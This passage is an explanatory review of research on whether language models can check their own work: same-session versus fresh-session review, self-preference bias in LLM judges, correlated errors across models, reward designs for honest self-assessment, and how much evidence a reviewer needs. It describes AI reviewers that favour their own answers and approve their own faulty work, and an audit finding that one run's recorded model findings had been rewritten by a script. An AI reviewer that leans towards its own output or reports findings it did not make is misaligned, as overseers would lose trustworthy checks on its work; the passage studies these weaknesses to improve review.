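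Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, all in one conversation and without outside help. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, used school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Accuracy fell for every model on both:

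| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, maths | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, everyday knowledge | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2, maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
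| Llama-2, everyday knowledge | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Some of these drops in accuracy are tiny. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so GPT-4-Turbo's final loss on maths was three questions. But chance can't explain why GPT-3.5's score on everyday knowledge halved after one review. Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to review its answers pushed it towards other options, since the wrong options in that test often look relevant.

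The wording of the request mattered too. Llama-2's maths accuracy fell to 43.5% after one review when it was told that the answer might be incorrect and asked for any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. In the latitude experiments, Gemma also gave too much weight to a suggestion that it was wrong.

Earlier studies had reported gains from some of the same methods because the experimenters used the answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on everyday-knowledge questions. The rule prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but a developer who had the answer key wouldn't need the model to review its answers.

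Without the key, even a fairly good reviewer can lower accuracy if most of the answers were right to begin with. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured both kinds of change for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. With one method of self-checking, the model corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. With those rates, 1,000 answers would change like this:

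| Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 45 | 163 | 718 |
| 800 | 60 | 82 | 822 |
| 900 | 68 | 41 | 873 |
| 950 | 71 | 20 | 899 |

The review helps only if fewer than about 845 of the answers were right at first. Real rates would vary with the questions, and a strong model's few remaining errors are probably the ones it finds hardest to correct. Still, the arithmetic shows why a second look was risky for GPT-4. It had already got 95.5% of the maths problems right, so it had few errors to fix and many correct answers it could change to wrong ones.

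Tie and colleagues' wider results are more favourable to self-correction than those of Huang and colleagues. They tested 11 methods on about 100 questions from each of seven sets. One method, in which the model repeatedly criticises and revises its answer, raised average accuracy on competition maths from 75.1% to 81.8%. But RCI, which Huang and colleagues had also tested, raised accuracy on school maths by only half a percentage point and lowered it on everyday knowledge by nearly four.

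Among the methods that need no extra training, repeated criticism produced the largest average gain, but that gain is also the least convincing. On a set of hard science questions, it raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. Each question has four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%, and something other than ignorance must have lowered the accuracy of the first answers. Huang and colleagues had earlier described a similar problem, in which the request for a review contained a better explanation of the task than the original prompt. Tie and colleagues also found that models trained to reason gained little, perhaps because they already check their work before they answer.

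Kamoi and colleagues surveyed this field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). According to Song's summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), they traced the failures to the step where the model looks for errors, not where it fixes them. This makes the research relevant to reviewing, which is mostly finding errors.

But these experiments compare a same-session review with no review. A fresh reviewer might have changed just as many right answers to wrong ones. The models also tended to give up right answers, which is the opposite of an author approving faulty work.

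A side experiment by Huang and colleagues comes a little closer to comparing the same session with a fresh one. They had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to maths problems, and compared this with taking a majority vote among copies that answered separately. Using nine answers each, the discussion got 83.0% of the problems right and the vote got 88.2%. Keeping the attempts separate may have helped, but the two methods also chose their final answers differently.

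### Checks made out of sight of the draft

Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 can recognise most of their own false claims when asked about them in a new session. In one example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not a prime number because 13 × 745 = 9677. The researchers then asked in a new session whether 9677 is divisible by 13. On questions like this, GPT-4 recognised its false factors in 346 of 374 cases, but ChatGPT did so in only 125 of 339. When the false claim was about a flight between two cities, both models recognised it more than 94% of the time.

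This shows that the models often had the knowledge to reject their claims, but it doesn't show that they needed a new session to use it, because the researchers didn't ask the same questions in the original conversation. Like Chen and colleagues, they pointed the model to the exact claim that was wrong. And in the prime number task, the right answer to every question was "no", so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

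*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a direct comparison. In its method, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft's facts, answers them and revises the draft. For example, a model that lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York might write the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answer "Chicago" and remove her from the list.

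The researchers varied whether the model could see the draft while it answered the questions. They worried that a model with its mistake in view would simply repeat it. Their main tests used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023:

| Task and measure | Draft | Checked with the draft visible | Draft hidden, questions answered together | Draft hidden, questions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
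| Lists of people by profession and birthplace (precision) | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories (precision) | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Short factual questions (F1) | 39% | 46% | not reported | 48% |

Checking helped even with the draft in view, and hiding the draft helped a little more. On the category lists, the average number of correct entries fell from 0.55 in the draft to 0.30 after a check with the draft visible, but only to 0.50 when the model answered the questions together without seeing the draft. The extra gain therefore doesn't seem to come simply from deleting more names. The model was better at telling correct entries from wrong ones when it couldn't see the draft.

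The samples are small, though. On the 56 questions about people, the model gave roughly 23 right names and 55 wrong ones when the draft was visible, compared with 21 right and 38 wrong when the draft was hidden and it answered the questions together. On the short factual questions, the results with the draft visible and hidden differed by only two points.

Llama 65B had no training as an assistant, so this result can't come from a learned tendency to avoid criticising its own messages. More likely, the model conditions on whatever text is in its context. However, hiding the draft wouldn't correct errors in the model's knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the method relies on that knowledge, so it can confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering.

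The model also reads the draft at two steps of the method, when it decides what to ask and when it revises. The method is therefore not equivalent to a fresh session, but it suggests that a reviewer can benefit from working out the facts before looking at the author's version.

### The same work under four conditions

The most direct comparison is Song's *Cross-Context Review*, the experiment with the planted weekend bug. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each, 150 in all: a wrong fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in a real setting, something a reader could misunderstand and an omission.

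The same model then looked for errors under four conditions, three times for each piece of work, which made 360 reviews. The conditions were a same-session review, a second review later in the same conversation, a fresh session that received only the work, and a fresh session that also received the user's original request. Song has since corrected the paper, and the results now read:

| Review | F1 | Precision | Recall |
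|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| One same-session review | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Fresh session with the original request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Second same-session review | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

The fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than a single same-session review, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The same-session review found slightly more of the planted errors, but it also made more claims that matched none of them. The only robust difference is between the fresh session and the second same-session review (p = 0.011 after adjusting for multiple comparisons).

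Fresh and same-session reviews also found much the same errors. In pairs with one review of each kind, both reviews found an average of 59.9% of the errors that at least one of them found. The figure was 52.2% for two fresh reviews and 61.8% for two same-session reviews. If the conversation had hidden certain kinds of error from the author, mixed pairs should have agreed less often than pairs of the same kind, but their rate fell between the other two.

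The experiment was too small to show that fresh and same-session review work equally well. It used only 30 pieces of work, and their scores varied widely. In the first of the three runs, the gap between the two kinds of review had a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging over more runs reduces that error, but a study of this size could still miss a real advantage of several points.

The instructions for the second same-session review may explain its poor score more simply than author bias does. According to the experiment's script, the model was told that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it hadn't criticised before. A model that followed this instruction would leave out errors it had already reported.

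A fairer comparison counts every error that either of two reviews found. In the first run, the two same-session reviews together found 53 of the 150 errors, and a pair of fresh reviews found 64. But other pairs of fresh reviews found as few as 45, so this difference may also be due to chance.

In the comparison between fresh and same-session review, only the same-session reviewer could see the user's request. If knowing the request affects a review, the experiment also can't separate that effect from the effect of the rest of the conversation.

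### How the lead shrank

The first version of the paper reported a much stronger result. It gave an F1 of 24.6% for a single same-session review, described the fresh session's advantage as statistically significant (p = 0.008), and concluded that the benefit came from "context separation itself".

Part of that advantage came from a run that Song has since excluded. Song ran the reviews through Claude Code, and the main session copied their findings into files without keeping the original replies. In a later audit, Song found that 92% of the descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Nobody can now confirm that those findings were unedited reviews by the model. The run also had the lowest score of the three:

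| Review (F1) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| One same-session review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| Fresh session with the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second same-session review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The original p-value of 0.008 used only the first run, in which the fresh session did far better than in the other two. The first version also reported that the ranking held in all three runs, but the fresh session came first only once. A test on all three runs gives p = 0.021 even with the doubtful run included, and that result is no longer significant after adjustment for the nine comparisons in Song's later paper.

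Excluding one run doesn't make the rest reliable. The other same-model records also lack the original replies, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song describes these records as unverified. The exact prompts the sessions received are missing too, so the wording of the requests comes from the script that specified them.

The stronger claims from the first version of Song (2026) still circulate. Wizwand, a site that collects papers and benchmark results, has carried the original abstract, which gives a p-value of 0.008 and states that repetition can't explain the advantage. That statement relied on finding no significant difference between one and two same-session reviews (p = 0.11), which isn't evidence that they are equal. The score of 24.6% for same-session review is also from the uncorrected results.

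### How the experiment counted errors

Both versions used a program to decide whether a reviewer had found a planted error. A finding needed at least 2 points to count. It got 3 points for naming the same line as the error or 1 for naming a line within five of it, up to 4 for sharing keywords with the error's description, and 1 for giving the right type of error.

A comment therefore only had to point to the same line as a planted error to count as finding it. If a reviewer complained about a variable name on the line with the weekend bug, the program would count that as finding the bug. If a reviewer found a real mistake that the model had made while writing the code, the program would count the finding as false unless it happened to match a planted error. Song didn't check the program's decisions by hand, so the precision figures may be too low and the recall figures too high.

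The language of the reviews could also have affected the scores. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean. The keywords came from Korean descriptions, so the program may have missed some English findings and made the fresh session look worse than it was. But the first version of the paper suggests that the model may reason better in English, which would have helped the fresh session. Song's data can't show which effect was larger.

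The way Song planted the errors is a more serious limitation. The model added them in separate sessions after writing the work, so a same-session reviewer was not checking mistakes it had made in that conversation. If the original text was still in the conversation, the reviewer could also have found the errors by comparing the two versions.

If a model had reasoned its way to a faulty patch, its conversation would contain arguments for the fault rather than a correct version of the text. Khullar and colleagues tested patches that the models had written themselves and found that the models were worse at telling sound patches from faulty ones outside a fresh context. They also asked for ratings, whereas Song asked for a list of errors. A model could list as many errors as it would in a fresh context and still be too willing to approve the work. The two results are therefore compatible, and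 Song's small difference is weak evidence about how a coding agent judges its own mistakes.

### Reviews of the paper itself

An appendix to the paper's first version describes how Song used fresh sessions to check it. One session wrote the draft. A second session, without access to that conversation, found 15 errors, including two serious mismatches between the numbers in the abstract and those in the tables. A later session checked the references and found that seven of the 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names and that three cited works were missing from the list.

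Nobody asked the session that wrote the draft to look for these 25 errors, so we don't know how many it would have found. The later session also had a different task, checking references, which may be why it caught the false names. The original session might have caught them too if it had been given that task.

The paper's main claim was still overstated after both reviews. No reviewer could have known from the text alone that one run's findings appeared in a script. But a critical reader could have questioned why the tests used only the first run, which the published version disclosed, and why a non-significant difference was treated as proof that a second review doesn't help.

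Song found the problem with the excluded run while using Claude Code to check a later paper against the session records. The earlier reviewers had a fresh context, but they would also have needed the evidence behind the results to find this problem.

### More rounds of review

Song's follow-up experiment, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), tested whether a fresh reviewer does better with a second round. The results don't depend on the doubtful records, because Song ran new sessions for every condition. But the follow-up reuses the same 30 pieces of work and planted errors, and it cites the first version's claims as established. It also has no same-session reviews for comparison, so it can't support its statement that separating the contexts is "necessary and sufficient".

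Every review began with a fresh session that saw only the work. In three of the conditions, another session then reviewed the work again. It saw either the first reviewer's questions, those questions with answers, or nothing except the work. The averages for each piece of work, which contained five planted errors, were:

| Review | Planted errors found | False findings | Repeated findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
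| One fresh review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |
| Second round with only the work | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |

Across all 30 pieces of work, the two-round version with questions and answers found about 12 more planted errors than a single review, but it also produced about 97 more false findings. Song suggests that a reviewer who has already found the obvious errors feels pressure to find something else and so reports doubtful findings.

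The scoring exaggerates the harm from a second review. If two reviewers found the same error, the second finding counted against precision, although a developer might welcome the confirmation. This lowered the score most when the second reviewer saw only the work, because that reviewer didn't know what the first had reported. Excluding repeated findings, the averages in the table give an F1 of about 41% for one review and 35% for two independent ones, which shrinks the gap from 11 points to about 6.

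The answers to the reviewer's questions barely changed the result, but this is weak evidence about whether a reviewer should consult the author. The session standing in for the author was given only the work and the questions, not the original conversation, so its answers couldn't identify which shortcuts the author had taken or which alternatives the author had rejected. The answers could also distract the reviewer. In one early trial, three of the four new findings were criticisms of the answers instead of the work.

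The follow-up also shows how much the scores depend on the details of an experiment. A single fresh review scored 37.6%, compared with 28.6% in the original study of the same work. Song attributes the rise to a better program for matching Korean text. But the new reviews also averaged 9.3 findings, up from 4.5. A matching program can't change that number, so the reviews themselves must have changed, perhaps because of the prompt or the software. The rise in score is six times as large as the corrected gap between fresh and same-session review.

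For developers who can run more than one review, Song recommends running three separately and keeping only the findings that appear in at least two. This scored 39.3%, well above any of the second rounds but less than two points above a single fresh review. For most developers, that is a small improvement for three times as many reviews.

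## A fresh copy of the author compared with a different model

A new session clears the conversation, but a fresh copy of the author keeps any misconception it learned in training, such as the belief that Saturday is day 6. It will also tend to forget the same edge cases and favour the same style of code. A different model may have other gaps and habits, so it could catch errors that a copy would approve. But it has learned from much of the same text, so it may also make many of the same mistakes.

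### Checking answers from the same model, family or another family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models both as solvers and as checkers. They used nine sets of problems: one each of Sudoku, another type of logic puzzle and matrix multiplication, two of maths problems, and four of questions on common sense, natural science and social science. The main comparison covers 21 models from four families (groups of related models of different sizes). Each model checked answers from itself, the rest of its family and the other families.

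The checker was told it was a teacher marking a student's answer, and it saw only the problem and the answer. Even a model checking its own work started from a fresh context, so any weakness in self-checking here can't come from the history of producing the answer.

Lu and colleagues measure a checker's usefulness by its verifier gain, which is its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the solver's accuracy. The measure assumes that the solver keeps producing new answers until the checker accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right equals the checker's precision, so the gain is the improvement in accuracy over taking the solver's first answer.

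Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The precision is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

and the gain is about 22 percentage points. If the checker accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, its precision falls to 0.54 / 0.78, or about 69%, and the gain is only about 9 points.

A checker can be right most of the time and still have no gain. If a solver is right 90% of the time and the checker accepts everything, 90% of the checker's verdicts are correct, but the system is no better than the solver alone. Gain also doesn't reflect how much good work the checker rejects. A checker that accepts 45% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones has the same gain as one that accepts 90% and 30%. Treating the two as equal makes sense if it's easy to get another answer, but not for a developer who has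 one patch and wants to know whether to merge it.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. More accurate models did not gain more from self-checking than weaker ones. Compared with weaker models, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from themselves or models in their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

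Part of the difference in gain may come from the answers being checked rather than from the checker. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones produces a gain of 26 points when the solver is right 30% of the time, but only 6 points when the solver is right 90% of the time. A strong model checking its own answers has few errors to remove, while the other families include much weaker solvers. A strong model's wrong answers may also be harder to spot. These averages therefore don't show how much would change if a developer replaced a fresh copy of the author with a different model of equal ability.

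### Similar solutions and errors already caught

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar different models' solutions were by converting the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the lists for each pair. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Among the 108 pairings of models from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

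This suggests that a reviewer should approach problems differently from the author. But two strong models may write similar solutions partly because both usually find the right method, in which case each would make few errors for the other to catch.

Self-checking may also bring only small gains because some models already check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers again.

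A poor result on the second check may then occur because the first check already removed errors, not because the model favours its own work. The same is true of programmers who review code they have already corrected. The phrase count is indirect evidence, since a model can write "wait" without catching anything. But it fits the finding that, after training in reasoning, Qwen models gained less from checking their own answers and more from checking those of other model families.

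Checking helped most with maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles, and least with factual questions. Someone can check a finished Sudoku by its rules without being able to solve it, but a reviewer usually has to know a fact to check it. A fresh copy might therefore catch the author's slip in arithmetic, but it is unlikely to correct a fact the author got wrong.

### Self-preference in a fresh context

A fresh copy may also approve faulty work because it prefers its own kind of answer. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for this preference using news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote them. If two models judged by the same standard, the rates at which each preferred its own summary to the other's would add up to 100%.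 The total was higher for every pair of models.

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers suspect that recognition causes the preference but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it.

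Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri propose in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that models favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, as it usually does with its own writing. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, to a similar degree whether or not the replies were their own. If they are right, hiding the author's name would not reduce this bias, and a closely related model might share much of it.

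GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference in this study, but the researchers could not measure its perplexity. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. This gap of 52 percentage points may overstate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these comparisons, so a judge that was unsure would be right more often if it guessed in GPT-4's favour, and such guesses widen the gap.

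*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines when a model's preference for its own answers is justified, using maths, coding and knowledge questions with known answers. It looks at comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

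Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such comparisons, and it chooses its own answer in all 96. If it also chooses its own answer in at least 3 of the other 4, about 96% of its self-preference is justified, even though it has missed nearly all of its errors. A high rate of justified self-preference is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would review its own faulty patches.

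Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether such mistakes show favouritism. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose it. Across repeats of four earlier studies, that rate accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

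The other results were mixed. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong maths answers 20 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, though this figure is based on only 20 problems. On general knowledge questions, the difference was 19 points. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to favour their own inferior summaries than those of other models. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that result depends on its judgments.

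This is only partly reassuring for a developer. A fresh copy that can't recognise a fault will approve the patch whether the cause is favouritism or ignorance. But if it would approve the same fault in another author's patch, the developer needs a reviewer with more knowledge, and a different model of the same ability may not be enough. It is also unclear whether more reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced unjustified self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with a stricter comparison.

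Models from 2026 still show self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the average gap by less than a tenth of a place.

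This comparison keeps the answer the same and changes only the judge, so a model can't appear biased simply by writing good answers. It doesn't show which judge is right, though, and doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. The result also depends on whether the judges rank or score the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Its scores may be low simply because it scores everything harshly.

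Models also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than models outside the family did, but this average includes each model's own answers, so it can't show how much they favour other models in the family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge text about images, found that in most pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge somewhat favoured the related model. A developer who replaces the author with another model from the same company may therefore keep part of the bias.

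### Errors that independent authors share

A reviewing model from another company may have no preference for the author's work and still miss a fault, because it would have made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, shows how often people working independently can make the same mistakes. They wanted to test a method that runs several independently written programs and takes a majority vote on the result. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

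Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran it on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But 1,255 of the million tests made at least two programs fail, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce by chance.

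About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The programmers had no shared conversation that could have misled them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing catches individual slips but misses shared misconceptions.

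Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs, written in three programming languages by five coding agents using models from several companies. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many agents made the same geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

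Using a different agent made only a modest difference. Of the 52 pairs of faulty programs from the same agent, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents (55%). Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very poor program had caused more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can outvote it. Some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs were wrong on each of them.

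*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared copies with different models more directly. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected improvement. A different model therefore adds more than another copy does, but much less than an independent opinion would.

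These experiments test whether models make the same mistakes when writing, and reviewing may be easier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could often recognise their own false claims when asked about them separately. A reviewer that would have chosen the wrong circle might still notice the problem when reading the code. The results give reason to expect shared blind spots in review, but they don't measure how many faults a different model would catch.

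Studies of questions and forecasts also find shared errors, but they disagree about whether relatives share more of them:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same errors if they were accurate or came from the same developer. If this trend continues, better models will catch fewer of each other's mistakes than their individual accuracy suggests.
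- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
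- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors had correlations of about 0.64 to 0.67 on the more reliable measures, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

Shared errors also make agreement less informative. If a second reviewer always makes the same errors as the first, its approval adds no information. Song suggests keeping only the findings that appear in at least two fresh reviews, but copies of one model can repeat the same false alarm.

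A developer can't always detect errors the reviewers share by questioning them further. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a test that looks for contradictions two models have in common. The test can reveal some shared errors without an answer key, but it misses cases where both models are consistently wrong in the same way, because their answers contain no contradiction.

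### Training a model to assess its own work

A developer can also train the author to judge its own work more accurately, instead of changing the reviewer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a model that writes mathematical proofs. When asked to write and assess a proof in the same reply, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier model could easily find flaws. The verifier had learned to score proofs from examples marked by mathematicians, so the difference between the two models' judgments reflects that training as well as the verifier's fresh view of the proof.

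The researchers then rewarded the author for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs. The verifier gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The author gave its own proof a score on the same scale and listed any problems. As long as the reply had the required format, the reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of own score × quality of critique

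The accuracy of the author's score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. The quality of the critique depends on whether the problems the author lists are real and justify its score. Without this part of the reward, the author could have invented flaws to explain a low score. The most the author can earn in each case is:

| Verifier's score | Author's own score | Highest possible reward |
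|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting that a proof has failed earns more than claiming it is correct, but fixing the proof earns far more than either. The author therefore has a reason to look for and correct errors before finishing.

After this training, Shao and colleagues had the model make 32 separate attempts at each of 31 competition problems and revise each attempt up to seven times. The proofs it scored highest were much better than the average attempt. Scoring all proofs more strictly would not have changed which ones ranked highest, so the model had learned to tell its better proofs from its worse ones.

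The verifier also judged those results, and the author had started its training from a copy of the verifier, so the two could miss the same errors. Mathematicians provided a more independent check on other competitions, where the trained model wrote the proofs and checked each one up to 64 times. The mathematicians confirmed full solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. On problems it had not fully solved, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

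A copy of the author can therefore be a capable reviewer, at least of competition proofs. The training also targeted self-assessment in the same reply as the work, where Khullar and colleagues found models least able to tell their sound patches from their faulty ones. But Shao and colleagues do not report whether the trained model would have judged the same proofs better in a new session. The training also still needed another reviewer, because the verifier supplied the scores. An author that misses a flaw still earns the full reward if the verifier misses it too.

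## Experiments on how much a reviewer should be shown

A fresh session contains only what someone puts into it, so a developer who opens one has to decide what to pass on. There are six kinds of material to choose from:

- the task and its rules, such as the user's request and the project's coding standards
- the artifact, such as a patch
- evidence, such as test results or the documents the author worked from
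- the author's reasoning, including any explanation written afterwards
- the author's own verdict, such as "this is safe to merge"
- the author's identity

A reviewer needs to see the work, but it is less clear whether seeing anything else helps. In Song's experiment, fresh reviewers who also saw the user's request did no better than those who saw only the work. But many of the planted errors, such as contradictions, were visible in the work itself. Reviewers can find other errors only by comparing the work with something else.

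### Hiding the task or the evidence

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied errors of this second kind in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They had models judge the same outputs with and without the material each output was supposed to be consistent with. This was usually a source text, such as a news article or a set of retrieved passages, but in some tests it was the instruction itself.

In one example, a user asked what people typically pay to add a storey to a house. The AI system found three relevant passages but replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

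The same reply would have been correct if the passages had contained nothing about cost. A judge that sees only the reply has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, no matter how clever it is or how closely it studies the reply. Similarly, a reviewer who hasn't been told about a privacy rule can't know that a well-written patch breaks it.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had already checked against source documents. Each judge's score was the average of the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it left alone, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Claude Opus 4.8, which costs at least ten times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored far lower without the documents than Gemini did with them.

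In another test, people had marked 562 errors in 400 answers. Gemini found 366 of them (65%) without the sources and 514 (91%) with them. This result depends on a small language model, which decided whether each of Gemini's complaints matched a marked error. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, Gemini did slightly better without the sources (95% against 92%), because it quoted so much of each answer that it nearly always included the faulty part. The test on 1,100 claims is better evidence because it needed no such matching.

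A reviewer without the evidence may also raise more false alarms. When Gemini judged news summaries without the original articles, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the articles, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and only 31% of the correct ones.

### Acting on an uninformed reviewer's advice

False alarms do more damage when someone acts on them. Kumar and colleagues therefore had small open models revise their own work after reading Gemini's comments. The tasks were to follow instructions with checkable rules (on length or format, for example), to answer factual questions and to solve school maths problems. The researchers scored the revised work automatically, without using a judge:

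| | Rules followed | Questions answered correctly | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Advice from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Advice from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No advice, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
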